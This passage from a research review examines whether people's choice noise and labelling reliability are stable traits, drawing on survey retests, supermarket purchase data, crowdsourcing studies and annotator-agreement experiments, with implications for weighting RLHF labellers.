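Retests are expensive, and it would be easier to ask people how reliable their answers are. *Accounting For Individual-Specific Reliability of Self-Assessed Measures of Economic Preferences* (Dohmen and Jagelka, 2023) tested this approach in a survey of 651 people aged 18 to 25 in Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants answered 87 questions about their personality, preferences, abilities and wellbeing, then answered them again two to eleven weeks later.

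Dohmen and Jagelka calculated a reliability score for each person by putting all 87 answers on a common scale and correlating the person's first set with their second. An ordinary retest correlation is calculated across people for a single question. Near the end of the personality questions, they also asked how far people were "sure that my answers to these questions describe me accurately".

Replies to this question explained 16% of the variation in the personal scores, equivalent to a correlation of 0.4. No other single predictor in the study explained as much. People who were completely sure both times had retest correlations averaging 0.13 higher than everyone else's. So people know something about their own reliability, but not enough for a developer to rank individuals by asking them.

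The next best predictor was rushing. For the fastest 5%, who spent little more than two seconds per question, retest correlations on personality were 0.43 lower on average. Among the other participants, taking longer made no difference. Paying some participants an extra €3 made them spend almost two minutes more on the survey but did not make their answers more reliable, apparently because it did not stop anyone from rushing. If labelling is similar, removing the few people who rush would be more useful than ranking the rest by how long they take.

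Dohmen and Jagelka think reliability may be something like a trait. People's answers to the question about sureness correlated at 0.46 between the two waves, similar to other single survey questions. These answers also predicted reliability on subjects other than personality. But two waves give only one reliability score per person, so testing directly whether reliable people remain reliable would take at least a third wave.

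The personal scores have a version of the scale confound too. A person whose answers are all close to average has no distinctive pattern to reproduce, so a little noise greatly lowers the correlation, while someone with extreme answers can be equally noisy and still score highly. People who favour the ends of a scale might also say they are completely sure, which would create part of the link between sureness and reliability. Finally, the answers are self-descriptions rather than choices between options, and knowing one's own personality well is not obviously related to judging two pieces of code consistently.

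### More choices

In the first study by Nitsch and colleagues, the average ICC across the three displays was 0.45 with 20 choices per round. The second study had 40 choices, and its average was only slightly higher, at 0.48. If errors are independent, doubling the number of choices should raise a reliability of r to 2r/(1 + r), which would have taken 0.45 to about 0.62. Low reliability is usually attributed to too little data or the wrong model, and this comparison suggests that too little data is not the whole explanation.

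This is only a rough test, because the people were different, the first study was small and the CCEI is not a simple average, but it suggests that doubling the data gained little. Longer sessions also tire people. In the second study, the number of participants who called themselves very fatigued rose from 10 after the first round to 29 after the second. The simulations by Schaaf and colleagues also suggest that more data would help little. With the number of choices in their tasks, simulated people who were stable showed good reliability under the better estimation methods, but real people usually fell short of it.

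Testing people on more occasions may improve reliability more than collecting more choices in one sitting, because it averages out good and bad days as well as slips. *Reliability of gamified reinforcement learning in densely sampled longitudinal assessments* (2023) had people play a learning game in many separate runs. The ICC for sensitivity to reward was only 0.34, which makes a score from one run nearly useless. But if the rest of the variation is independent from run to run, an average over five runs would have a reliability of about 0.72, and over ten runs about 0.84. That reliability would apply to scores on this game, not necessarily to other tasks.

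### Better models and better-chosen questions

The strongest evidence that β can be reliable comes from Mkrtchian, Valton and Roiser (2023), in *Reliability of Decision-Making and Reinforcement Learning Computational Parameters*. They had 49 people choose between a certain amount and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes, then repeat the task two weeks later. In each session, they used 90 initial choices to find the offers between which that person was indifferent, then estimated β from another 120 choices centred on those offers.

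The agreement ICC for β was high, at 0.80 (95% interval 0.64 to 0.89), even though β rose with practice. Mkrtchian and colleagues cite earlier gambling studies that found retest correlations of roughly 0.3 to 0.6. They think that fitting the questions to each person may explain the improvement, though their model and task also differed in other ways. Their explanation is plausible because fixed questions can be close calls for one person and obvious for another, so differences in difficulty can be mistaken for differences in precision.

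When Mkrtchian and colleagues fitted both sessions in one model that also estimated the correlation between them, the reliability of β rose to 0.91. Zorowitz and colleagues also estimated reliability inside a model. Estimates of this kind measure how stable the underlying β is after accounting for measurement error. A developer with only one batch of comparisons has an estimate of β that still contains that error, so 0.80 better indicates how reliable the developer's estimate is.

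The same people also did a four-option learning task, where the results were weaker. Sensitivity to reward had an ICC of 0.52. The lapse rate had an ICC of 0.01, but lapse rates hardly varied between people in the first session, and the model could not recover them accurately even from simulated choices. The low ICC therefore doesn't show that a person's carelessness changes between sessions.

Mkrtchian and colleagues then tried to predict each person's second session from their first, which the CCEI had failed to do. In the gambling task, people's own parameters gave their later choices an average probability of 68%, compared with 50% for guessing. They predicted those choices better than other people's parameters or the group's typical values did. In the learning task, people's own parameters predicted no better than the typical values. Both tasks used the same people, the same interval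 and similar statistical methods, so a better model alone is not enough to make individual scores useful.

Even the gambling result may partly reflect people's preferences. The researchers estimated β together with each person's aversion to risk and to losses, and the predictions used all three. Risk aversion was nearly as stable as β, with an ICC of 0.78. The model raises gains to a power, like the one that Goeree and colleagues fitted to games. A gain of 30 points is worth 30 units to a risk-neutral person (a power of 1) but only about 5.5 to a risk-averse person with a power of 0.5. The risk-averse person then needs a much larger β to make equally decisive choices. Part of the stability of β could therefore come from a stable attitude to risk.

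## Cross-task studies: the same person in different kinds of choice

Someone who chooses between gambles with the same precision two weeks apart may still choose inconsistently when buying food. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the consistency of people's choices in an experiment with that of their supermarket purchases over two years and found no relationship. The paper describes itself as the first study of whether consistency carries over between such different kinds of choice.

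### Shoppers in an experiment and in the supermarket

The purchase records came from a chain of more than 400 supermarkets in southern China. The researchers selected 6,144 customers who had bought both meat and vegetables in each of 24 consecutive months, and 1,055 of them took part in an experiment at a nearby store. Each person made 22 investment choices, dividing 100 tokens between two accounts with different exchange rates. Only one account, chosen at random, would pay out.

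Each person received a CCEI for each set of choices, which measures how closely the choices fit one fixed set of tastes. In the supermarket data, each month counted as one choice between meat and vegetables. The average scores were almost identical, at 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket, but the rank correlation between people's two scores was −0.011. The sample was large enough that the 95% interval runs only from about −0.07 to 0.05, so a shopper's experimental score was almost no help in predicting their supermarket score.

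To find out whether the kind of choice or the setting was responsible, Chen and colleagues gave 302 other shoppers three tasks in one sitting: the investment task, sharing money with another shopper, and dividing 50 yuan between ham and tomatoes. The researchers also used purchase records to compare consistency across product categories and across years.

| Comparison | People | Rank correlation |
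|---|---|---|
| Investment task and supermarket | 1,055 | −0.011 |
| Investment task and sharing task | 302 | 0.412 |
| Investment task and food task | 302 | 0.305 |
| Sharing task and food task | 302 | 0.254 |
| Snacks and meat; vegetables and fruit | 822 | 0.173 |
| Snacks and vegetables; meat and fruit | 822 | −0.046 |
| Snacks and fruit; meat and vegetables | 822 | 0.096 |
| 2018 and 2019; 2020 and 2021 | 938 | 0.112 |
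| 2018 and 2020; 2019 and 2021 | 938 | 0.186 |
| 2018 and 2021; 2019 and 2020 | 938 | 0.143 |

They also calculated a correlation of 0.51 using data from an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which people made risky choices and chose between earlier and later payments.

Low reliability makes the correlations between experimental tasks look weaker than they are. The CCEI had a reliability of only about 0.5 in the retests by Nitsch and colleagues, so we should expect a correlation between tasks of at most about 0.5. By this rough standard, correlations of 0.412 and 0.51 leave little room for a person-by-task interaction, while 0.254 leaves much more.

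But people did all three tasks in one sitting, and each task used the same screen layout with 11 ready-made splits. Among people who favoured the middle options in the investment task, 45% also favoured them in the sharing task, compared with 20% of everyone else. A person can score well by following a simple rule, such as choosing the middle options, without weighing them up, so part of the correlation may come from habits that suit this layout. Comparing the ham-and-tomato task with real food shopping would have been most useful, but most of the 302 shoppers had bought too little to get a supermarket score.

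### How shopping records could hide a trait

The correlation between years averages only 0.15, even for the same people buying the same two categories from the same chain, which suggests that the supermarket scores are unreliable. If their reliability is 0.15 and that of the experimental score is 0.5, even a perfectly general trait would produce a correlation of only about 0.27 between the two scores (the square root of 0.15 × 0.5).

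Monthly aggregation may be part of the reason. Chen and colleagues added up each shopper's purchases for the month and calculated an average price per kilogram for each category. Suppose a shopper usually buys pork but buys a lot of beef when guests come. That month, the average price of meat rises and the shopper seems to buy more despite the increase, although no price in the shop has changed. Monthly totals can also hide real choice noise, because one careless purchase barely changes them. Shoppers' tastes also changed with the seasons, shifting towards vegetables in spring, and a test that assumes fixed tastes counts that as inconsistency.

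The supermarket data also left less room for scores to differ. Simulated shoppers who split their spending at random averaged a CCEI of 0.847, compared with 0.635 for random choices in the experiment. In another test, the researchers shuffled each person's choices across the prices that person had faced. In the experiment, 77% of people were clearly more consistent than their shuffled choices, but in the supermarket only 23% were. The supermarket share was about the same among people who had passed the test in the experiment and those who had failed it.

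The correlation between inconsistency in the experiment and in the supermarket stayed near zero in every robustness check. It was between −0.06 and 0.05 when the researchers used other measures of inconsistency, allowed for people misjudging prices, and adjusted for how strictly each shopper's prices tested consistency. It also barely changed when they looked only at pork and leafy vegetables, or when they assigned every shopper the same monthly prices.

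In one check, the scoring also required people to buy more of both foods as their spending rose. This made the supermarket scores much more stable, with correlations between years rising to between 0.45 and 0.50. Scores this stable should have revealed a general trait if there was one, but their correlation with the experiment was still only −0.016. Random error in the supermarket scores is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

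However, a score can be stable without measuring choice noise. A household whose steady tastes lead it to buy fewer vegetables whenever it spends more would break the added rule every year. Some shoppers also buy for large families, so their scores may partly reflect what other people want to eat. The study is strong evidence that the experimental score doesn't predict this supermarket score, but weaker evidence that careful investors are no more careful than others when they shop.

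### Consistency as several skills

Chen and colleagues suggest that consistency may be several skills rather than one. They compare it to intelligence, which psychologists first treated as a single ability and later divided into several, including reasoning about unfamiliar problems and using accumulated knowledge. The investment task was new and abstract to most participants, whereas shopping is routine.

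Different characteristics predicted consistency in the two settings. People who shopped more often were more consistent in the supermarket but not in the experiment. People who scored higher on a short reasoning test were better at avoiding plainly inferior splits in the investment task but were no more consistent in the supermarket.

The comparison with intelligence does not rule out a general component, since people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Research on what makes people choose noisily provides better evidence for a trait.

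### Cognitive ability and errors

Cognitive ability is a lasting difference between people, so if it reduces errors in many kinds of choice, some of people's precision must carry over from one kind to another. In *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences*, Mechera-Ostrovsky, Heinke and colleagues (2022) concluded that ability does reduce errors, based on a meta-analysis of 30 studies with 62 estimates of the link between ability and risk aversion. Some of the studies had found that more able people take more risks, and others the opposite.

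Errors can produce both results. Suppose a person would take the safe option in eight of ten choices if they paid full attention, but answers four of the ten at random. On average, they then take the safe option 6.8 times and look bolder than they are. In a second task, where they would take the safe option only twice with full attention, the same error rate raises the average to 3.2 and makes them look more cautious than they are. So if less able people make more errors, ability will seem to go with caution in the first task and with boldness in the second.

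The meta-analysis found no credible link between ability and risk aversion overall, and Mechera-Ostrovsky and colleagues concluded that biases of this kind in the tasks explain the apparent links. This supports a general component of choice noise only indirectly, because they combined correlations of ability with risk aversion, not with precision. In the Chinese supermarket study, scores on the reasoning test were not significantly related to the CCEI, even in the experiment. But the test had only seven puzzles, and many people's CCEI was close to the maximum.

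### Effort as a source of noise

People may also choose noisily because they don't think a question is worth the effort. In *Separating Preferences from Endogenous Effort and Cognitive Noise in Observed Decisions*, Belzil and Jagelka (2025) separated this noise from the noise that remains when people try. Their data came from 1,224 Canadian students in their last year of high school, who each made 55 choices between a safer and a riskier gamble.

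In their model, a person makes enough effort to choose properly with probability E and otherwise tosses a coin:

P(riskier gamble) = E × P(prefers riskier gamble) + (1 − E) × 0.5.

E rises with the benefit of choosing well, which depends on how far apart the gambles are in average payoff. It falls with complexity and fatigue. Each person has their own baseline effort and sensitivity to these costs and benefits. The noise that remains at full effort, which the researchers call cognitive noise, consists of random shifts in a person's attitude to risk.

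The students saw the gambles in two kinds of ordered list. In the simpler lists, the prizes stayed the same and the chance of the higher prize rose by ten percentage points from row to row, so the riskier gamble became steadily more attractive. The more complex lists varied the prizes instead and had no obvious pattern. Almost 90% of students never reversed themselves within a simpler list, for example by going back to the safer gamble after the riskier one had become even better. In the complex lists, two-thirds reversed themselves at least once.

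Belzil and Jagelka estimated that the median student made enough effort nearly all the time on the simpler choices but only about 60% of the time on the complex ones. At 60%, a student with no cognitive noise picks their preferred gamble 80% of the time, because half of their random choices are right by chance. For the median student, switching from complex to simple choices raised E by 30%. A one-standard-deviation increase in the stakes raised it by 7%, and the same increase in fatigue lowered it by 2%. These results contradict Christiano and colleagues' assumption that people answer at random at a constant rate. If labellers behave similarly, a developer could make them more precise by simplifying the comparisons.

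A source of noise can respond to the task and still be partly a trait, and the students' effort carried over to other settings. The students also made five choices from sets of six gambles. Those with higher estimated effort on the complex pairs were more consistent across these choices, with a correlation of −0.21 between effort and the spread of the implied risk attitudes. With controls for sex, attitude to risk, personality and self-rated skills, a one-standard-deviation increase in effort was also associated with a numeracy score 0.12 standard deviations higher and school grades 0.09 standard deviations higher.

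These relationships are real but small. A correlation of 0.21 accounts for about 4% of the variation, and the two tasks were closely related because the sets of six reused gambles from the complex pairs. The link to numeracy may also reflect skill rather than effort. Belzil and Jagelka infer effort from choices and define it relative to how hard each person finds the task, so a student who tries hard but struggles with percentages looks the same as one who doesn't try. Controlling for self-rated mathematical skill only partly solves this problem.

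Effort predicted students' scores on the numeracy test, which had no consequences for them, better than it predicted their grades. The researchers therefore suggest that effort when little is at stake and effort when a lot is at stake may be separate characteristics. If so, a score from a casual labelling job might not predict how carefully the same person works when a mistake could get them fired.

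In the model, effort can also change people's ranking. Suppose Kofi makes enough effort on 90% of simple comparisons but only 50% of complex ones, while Lena does so on 80% and 70%. If neither has any cognitive noise, Kofi picks his preferred answer in 95% of simple comparisons and Lena picks hers in 90%. On complex comparisons, the figures are 75% for Kofi and 85% for Lena. Men and women differed in a similar way in the Canadian data, where women's effort depended more on complexity than men's did, and less on stakes and fatigue.

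The distribution of cognitive noise was similar for the simpler and the complex choices. It was close to zero for the median student but substantial for a minority. This makes cognitive noise look more like a fixed characteristic, but it doesn't show that the same students were noisy both times. The researchers would have to correlate each student's cognitive noise on one design with their noise on the other. They cite earlier research in which people's inconsistencies in risky choices, in beliefs and in choices over time were related.

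### Personality, deliberation noise and guessing

*Relating Cognitive Skills and Personality Traits to Economic Preferences* (Chavez, Feng and colleagues, 2025) examines whether personality, as well as ability, is a source of noise in people's choices. In the study, 2,204 fifth-grade children in the Chinese city of Mianzhu chose between gambles in six lists and took a 60-item reasoning test. Homeroom teachers who had known the children for several years rated their personalities.

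The researchers' model separates guessing, in which a child answers without thinking, from deliberation noise, which disturbs the child's comparison of the two gambles. They estimated that boys guessed 13% of the time and girls 16%. Boys who scored one standard deviation higher on reasoning guessed less often, by about 7 percentage points, and girls by about 10. Greater conscientiousness was also associated with less deliberation noise among boys, but not among girls.

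The evidence on personality is weaker than the evidence on ability. When the researchers tested ability and all five personality traits together, the effect on deliberation noise was not significant at the 5% level for boys (p = 0.070) or girls (p = 0.148). The traits that mattered also differed between boys and girls, so some of the individual results may be due to chance.

Chavez and colleagues also split each kind of noise into a persistent part, which is the same in all of a child's choices, and a part that changes from choice to choice. The persistent part made up about 40% of the variance in deliberation noise and 55% of the variance in the random influences on guessing. The two persistent parts mean different things, so these figures alone don't show that choice noise is largely a trait.

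The persistent part of deliberation shifts a child's choices towards the same side every time, for example towards the safer gamble. A child with a large shift would give the same answer if asked again. Because choice noise is defined as inconsistency, this is closer to a steady bias, or to a preference missing from the model, than to low precision. The persistent part of guessing is better evidence for a trait, because it means that some children guess more than others throughout the lists. But all the choices were between gambles and came from one survey, so the result does not show that the same children would guess more on another task or in another year.

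The study also shows how much an estimate of noise depends on the rest of the model. The table gives the estimated size of the part of deliberation noise that changes from choice to choice. The simple model leaves out guessing, persistent noise, ability and personality. The two full models differ only in how they turn money into value.

| Model | Boys | Girls |
|---|---|---|
| Simple model, constant relative risk aversion | 1.37 | 1.06 |
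| Full model, constant relative risk aversion | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Full model, risk aversion varies with the amount of money | 0.56 | 0.89 |

The same choices make boys look noisier than girls in the simple model, about as noisy in the second and much less noisy in the third. Because of the scale confound, changing the assumed values of the prizes also changes how much noise is needed to explain the children's choices.

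### How the noise model changes the correlation

The same problem affects correlations between tasks. Haeffner, Barretto-Garcia and Lopez-Guzman (2024), in *Choice Stochasticity and Cognitive Imprecision Across Value Tasks*, analysed the choices of 42 adults in two tasks. In one, people chose between $5 for certain and a gamble. In the other, they chose between a smaller amount of money immediately and a larger amount later. The researchers estimated each person's noise in both tasks under two different rules. The first is the ordinary logit rule, which uses the difference in value. The second replaces that difference with the logarithm of the ratio of the values:

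P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × log(value of A / value of B))).

Under the first rule, telling a value of 20 from 10 is as easy as telling 110 from 100. Under the second, telling 20 from 10 is much easier, because 20 is twice as large as 10 while 110 is only 10% larger than 100. The second rule comes from the theory that people perceive large quantities less precisely than small ones.

People who were noisy in one task tended to be noisy in the other under both rules, but the correlation was 0.65 with the difference rule and only 0.31 with the ratio rule. Changing the formula therefore reduced the share of variance common to the two tasks from 42% to 10%. Both correlations are uncertain because the sample had only 42 people. The 95% intervals are about 0.43 to 0.80 for the difference rule and 0.01 to 0.56 for the ratio rule.

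The higher correlation may come partly from people's attitudes to risk. Under the difference rule, the noise estimate correlated at −0.88 with attitude to risk, so the two were almost the same measurement. The reason is again the power that turns money into value, which is lower for more risk-averse people. Suppose two people choose between $5 for certain and a 50% chance of $40. For a risk-neutral person with a power of 1, the values are 5 and 20, a difference of 15. For a risk-averse person with a power of 0.5, they are about 2.2 and 3.2, a difference of 0.9. If both take the gamble equally often, the risk-averse person's β must be 16 times as large as the risk-neutral person's under the difference rule, but only 4 times as large under the ratio rule.

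The values in the delay task also depend on such a power, so a risk-averse person could get a high β in both tasks without being especially careful in either. Under the ratio rule, noise was no longer significantly related to attitude to risk, but its correlation with impatience was 0.44, so neither rule fully separates noise from preferences.

Haeffner and colleagues conclude that choice noise is similar across the two tasks whichever rule is used. They favour the ratio rule because it also predicts how noise should relate to risk-taking and impatience, but they do not report which rule fits the choices better. This would matter to a developer who wanted to use scores from one task in the other, because people's raw scores on the first task would predict their scores on the second better than the group average if the correlation were 0.65, but worse if it were 0.31.

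## Labelling data: the same annotator over time and across subjects

Labelling projects provide more direct evidence about labellers than choices between gambles or groceries do, especially when the same people label the same items twice or work on several subjects.

### Measuring a labeller's agreement with themselves

Intra-annotator agreement is how often a labeller gives the same label to the same item on a second occasion. If someone marks 100 comments as offensive or inoffensive, and gives 80 of them the same label two weeks later, their agreement is 80%. Some of that is luck, because a person who guesses between two labels repeats half of them. Researchers often correct for luck with a statistic called kappa:

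κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If guesses would be spread evenly across the labels, 80% agreement gives a κ of 0.6 with two labels and 0.7 with three.

Agreement also depends on the items, since people repeat easy judgements more often than close ones. It depends on the scale too. For *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of pairs of chatbot answers from 1 to 5, then rated some pairs again in reverse order after a long delay. They repeated their exact rating of overall similarity in only 16 of 24 cases, but their ratings changed by a third of a point on average.

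Memory can inflate a labeller's agreement with their own earlier choices. Suppose a labeller with a precision (β) of 1 compares two responses with a value gap of 1. Without memory of their first choice, they would repeat it 61% of the time. If they remember and copy half of their first choices, agreement rises to 80%, and a developer who knows the gap would estimate β at about 2.1. Labellers with good memories would also look more precise than equally careful labellers with bad ones.

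In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) searched the main archive of research on language processing and found that only 56 of more than 80,000 papers reported intra-annotator agreement. More than half of the 56 were about machine translation. Fifteen gave too little information to work out how long annotators waited before relabelling, and most of the others repeated items in the same session, when annotators are most likely to remember their first labels.

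Two of the 56 papers compared different intervals between the first and second time people labelled the same items. In one, people matched words in a sentence to words in its translation, and their consistency fell steadily as the interval grew from one week to a month. In the other, people's ratings became less consistent as the interval grew from a few minutes to a few days. Either fading memory or a gradual change in people's standards would explain both results.

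### Relabelling after days or weeks

*Consistency is Key* then reports its own experiment, with two rounds of labelling two weeks apart. Thirty people recruited online began it, and 16 completed both rounds of four tasks of 50 items each. They judged whether a text was offensive, whether its sentiment was positive, negative or objective, whether one sentence followed from another (entailment), and whether an expression referred to something (anaphora). The last column of the table corrects for chance by assuming that a guesser would use all labels equally often.

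| Task | Number of labels | Two people agree | Same person agrees | Same person, κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offence | 2 | 68.3% | 74.4% | 0.49 |
| Sentiment | 3 | 63.6% | 69.2% | 0.54 |
| Entailment | 3 | 58.6% | 72.6% | 0.59 |
| Anaphora | 2 | 76.2% | 80.5% | 0.61 |
| All tasks | | 66.7% | 74.2% | |

People changed about a quarter of their labels. That is probably more than they would change in an ordinary batch, because the researchers chose items that earlier labellers had disagreed on.

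The results also help to distinguish noise from differences in values. If all 16 people had shared the same values and precision, two different people would have agreed as often as one person agreed with themselves. They would then have disagreed about 26% of the time, but they actually disagreed 33% of the time. So choice noise alone could explain more than three-quarters of the disagreement on these items. The share was lower for entailment, where each person may have interpreted the instructions consistently but differently from the others.

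This comparison works better for a whole task than for single items. The researchers expected people to label ambiguous items inconsistently, and subjective items consistently but differently from one another. But two experts who read and classified the items often disagreed, and their final classifications were not significantly related to the agreement rates.

The most important result for reliability weighting is that the 16 people were all about equally consistent. Each person relabelled 200 items, so sampling error in their overall agreement was only about 3 percentage points, small enough for large differences to be visible. The least careful people may have been among the 14 who dropped out, but a reliability score would have found little difference between those who stayed.

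In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (2023), Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran found a similar average agreement over a similar interval when people labelled hate speech. They also varied the language between English and German. They expected a different language to make labels less stable, because people tend to find offensive phrases milder in a second language, but it did not. This suggests that at least one change to the task can leave average consistency intact, though it doesn't show whether the same people remained the most consistent.

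Comparing chatbot answers is closer to what labellers do in RLHF. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. Ten of them returned three days later and repeated 75 of the comparisons without seeing their earlier choices.

| First judgement | Preferred the same answer again |
|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 (74%) |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (59%) |
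| All | 51 of 75 (68%) |

People who picked their favoured answer 80% of the time on each occasion would produce the overall rate of 68%. The higher rate for strong preferences fits the logit rule, though with so few comparisons the difference could be due to chance. People could also answer "about the same", so some of the changes were not complete reversals. Seven or eight repeats per person are too few to show who was more consistent. The researchers responded by filtering answers instead of people, and built and tested their reward model using only the strong preferences.

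### Stability over months of work

*A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) followed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Over three to nine months, workers described parts of images, wrote questions and answers about images, or checked questions and answers written by others. The researchers counted work as correct if most checkers approved it, and a check as correct if it matched the majority. They focused on workers who had completed at least 100 tasks.

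The table shows average accuracy at the start and end of a worker's time on a task, with the standard deviation between workers in brackets. The last column is a rough estimate of the correlation between workers' starting and final accuracy, calculated from the other figures and the spread of the changes.

| Task | Start | End | Average change per worker | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
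| Describing images | 97.9% (12.1) | 96.6% (9.1) | 3.3 points | 0.86 |
| Writing questions and answers | 88.4% (6.3) | 87.5% (6.0) | 3.1 points | 0.74 |
| Checking questions and answers | 88.1% (3.6) | 89.0% (4.0) | 3.1 points | 0.30 |

Hata and colleagues describe workers' quality as extremely stable, and in percentage points it was. But a three-point change matters more when workers differ little from one another. Early accuracy predicted later accuracy least well in checking, the task most like RLHF labelling.

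Workers differed more at writing questions and answers, and their early scores helped predict their later accuracy. The researchers used each worker's first five tasks, which contained 70 questions, to predict accuracy in the last tenth of that worker's work. The average error was 3.4 percentage points, compared with 6.9 when assuming that every worker had average accuracy. For the CCEI, by contrast, people's own scores predicted worse than the average did.

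However, workers who stay for months may be unusually steady. In a follow-up experiment with 1,134 workers, the researchers rejected work from some workers if their accuracy on test questions fell below 70%, and from others if it fell below 96%. The threshold had no significant effect on accuracy, but it did affect who stayed. Of the 267 workers who could see their rating and had to stay above 96%, 200 stopped after falling below that threshold. If workers in the original projects also left when their accuracy dropped, the remaining workers would make accuracy look more stable than it was.

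### Fatigue and drift

In a smaller project, described in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, their native language. Within about two months, agreement between the students (κ) fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. As the project went on, two of them more often gave the same label several times in a row, which may mean they were paying less attention.

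The students worked faster over time, but most of the increase in speed came before agreement fell. Longer tweets were no more likely to cause disagreement. The best predictor of disagreement was the time between the students' labels for the same tweet. When all three labelled it within a minute, κ was 0.98, compared with 0.65 when the first and last labels were more than a day apart.

A delay between two people's labels is unlikely to cause disagreement by itself. The later batches had longer delays and coincided with tests and assignment deadlines, so tiredness or lack of time may explain part of the pattern. For each of 901 tweets, all three students entered their labels within the same minute, which suggests that they sometimes worked side by side. They could have discussed their answers, although they were supposed to work independently.

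Because nobody labelled a tweet twice, the data also can't show whether the students became noisier or one of them adopted a new standard.

Some annotators' accuracy changes quickly within a session. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) uses CIFAR-10H, for which each annotator labelled 200 images. One annotator was almost perfect for about 120 images and then became much less accurate. Another improved at first, declined in the second half and then partly recovered. A score from the first 100 images would have placed the first annotator among the best. However, the researchers chose these annotators because they drifted, and average accuracy in the dataset was about 95%, so such large changes may be rare.

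A labeller's standards can also change between days without any increase in noise. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators labelled items from research papers, and one of the labels was "annoying". One annotator applied it to 5.6% of the items from 2026 in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch, so fatigue during a session doesn't explain the change. Each annotator also labelled 80 hidden repeats. This annotator kept 67 of their original labels and the other kept 61, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

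In *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026), agreement with reference labels ranged from 42% to 62% across individual labellers but only from 45% to 53% across sessions. The session range could be narrower because most of the session figures are averages over several people, which vary less than individual scores even if nobody has a lasting advantage. The comparison therefore does not by itself show that the person matters more than the session.

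### Accuracy from one task to another

Many companies give workers a short test before hiring them for a labelling project. In *Exploring Effectiveness of Inter-Microtask Qualification Tests in Crowdsourcing*, Morinaga, Saito and colleagues (2020) examined whether a test on one task improves the quality of work on another. Both tasks used images of cattle. The easy task was to look for a balloon-like membrane near a cow's hindquarters. The hard task was to decide whether one cow was mounting another and, if not, how many cows were visible and whether anything hid them.

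| Workers | Accuracy, easy task | Accuracy, hard task |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 91.3% | 64.5% |
| Passed the easy test | 93.2% | 71.7% |
| Passed the hard test | 96.4% | 76.1% |
| Held Amazon's Masters badge | 94.4% | 52.8% |

Each test improved accuracy on the other task, and the hard test was the better filter even for the easy task. This supports the idea that reliability has a general component, which Morinaga and colleagues suggest may be diligence. But workers whom Amazon had certified with its Masters badge did better than untested workers on the easy task and worse on the hard one. A person-by-task interaction would produce this kind of change in rank.

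The study is weak evidence for either effect because most groups had only 16 to 40 workers. The significance tests treated the thousands of labelled images as independent, although a few good workers could have raised the accuracy of a whole group. The figures also describe the combined answers of three workers per image, so they do not show whether people who were more accurate on one task were also more accurate on the other.

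Cognitive tests provide evidence from more varied tasks. In *Effect of Cognitive Abilities on Crowdsourcing Task Performance*, 102 workers took about six minutes of online tests and did five kinds of work, including proofreading, counting and judging sentiment. Their test scores correlated with their performance. In *CrowdCog*, Hettiachchi, Van Berkel and colleagues (2020) then used similar tests to match 574 workers to four kinds of task, which improved performance by 5% to 20% compared with generic or random assignment.

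The system could have improved results by giving less work to people who are weak at every task, by matching people to the tasks they do best if those differ from person to person, or both. The overall improvement does not show how much each contributed. The relevant skill may also be narrower than general ability. In *Effects of objective and subjective competence*, workers who scored higher on verbal comprehension judged the relevance of documents more reliably, but those who said they knew the topic well did not.

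*Cross-domain-aware Worker Selection with Training for Crowdsourced Annotation* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2024) estimates the correlations between tasks instead of assuming that accuracy carries over from one to another. In one example, workers who have classified elephants and planes must now identify flowers. Colour and shape help to distinguish both elephants and flowers, while size matters more for planes, so a worker's accuracy on elephants should predict their accuracy on flowers better than their accuracy on planes does. The method learns these relationships as workers answer practice questions and see the correct answers.

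It selected better workers than the comparison methods did, on both two real datasets and simulated ones. However, it also predicts how much each worker will improve with practice, so its success doesn't by itself show that accuracy on one subject strongly predicts accuracy on another.

### Inconsistency across kinds of harm

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed evidence on how consistently the same annotators rate different subjects. It covers two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. In an extreme case from PRISM, one annotator rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, and 17% of pairs of ratings for prompts with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points.

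To score annotators without repeated prompts, the researchers sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy. They then calculated an inconsistency ratio for each annotator on each theme with at least five rated prompts:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme / average variance of random sets of their ratings.

The random sets contain as many prompts as the theme. If an annotator's ratings have a variance of 400 within a theme and 625 in random sets, the ratio is 0.64. A ratio near 1 means that ratings vary about as much within a theme as they do across prompts chosen at random.

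A hierarchical model divided the variation in 2,216 of these ratios, from 97 annotators, into three parts.

| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Theme | 0.036 | 51% |
| Annotator | 0.008 | 11% |
| Everything else | 0.026 | 37% |

The theme effect is the same for every annotator, so it doesn't affect their ranking. Within a theme, lasting differences between annotators account for 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.026), or 24%, of the variance. Annotators' ratios on one theme should therefore correlate at only about 0.24 with their ratios on another. The other 76% of the variance combines the person-by-task interaction with sampling error, which is probably large when a ratio comes from as few as five prompts.

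Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is not a stable individual trait that can be predicted in advance. Their main evidence is that age, education, politics and psychological measures explained almost none of it. But a trait can be stable even if these characteristics do not predict it. Each annotator had ratios for about 23 themes on average. If the unexplained variation is independent from theme to theme, an average over 23 themes would have a reliability of about 0.88. That figure is probably too high, because one prompt can belong to several themes, but it suggests that a weak general tendency could become measurable across many subjects.

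### Why removing inconsistent annotators changed the average

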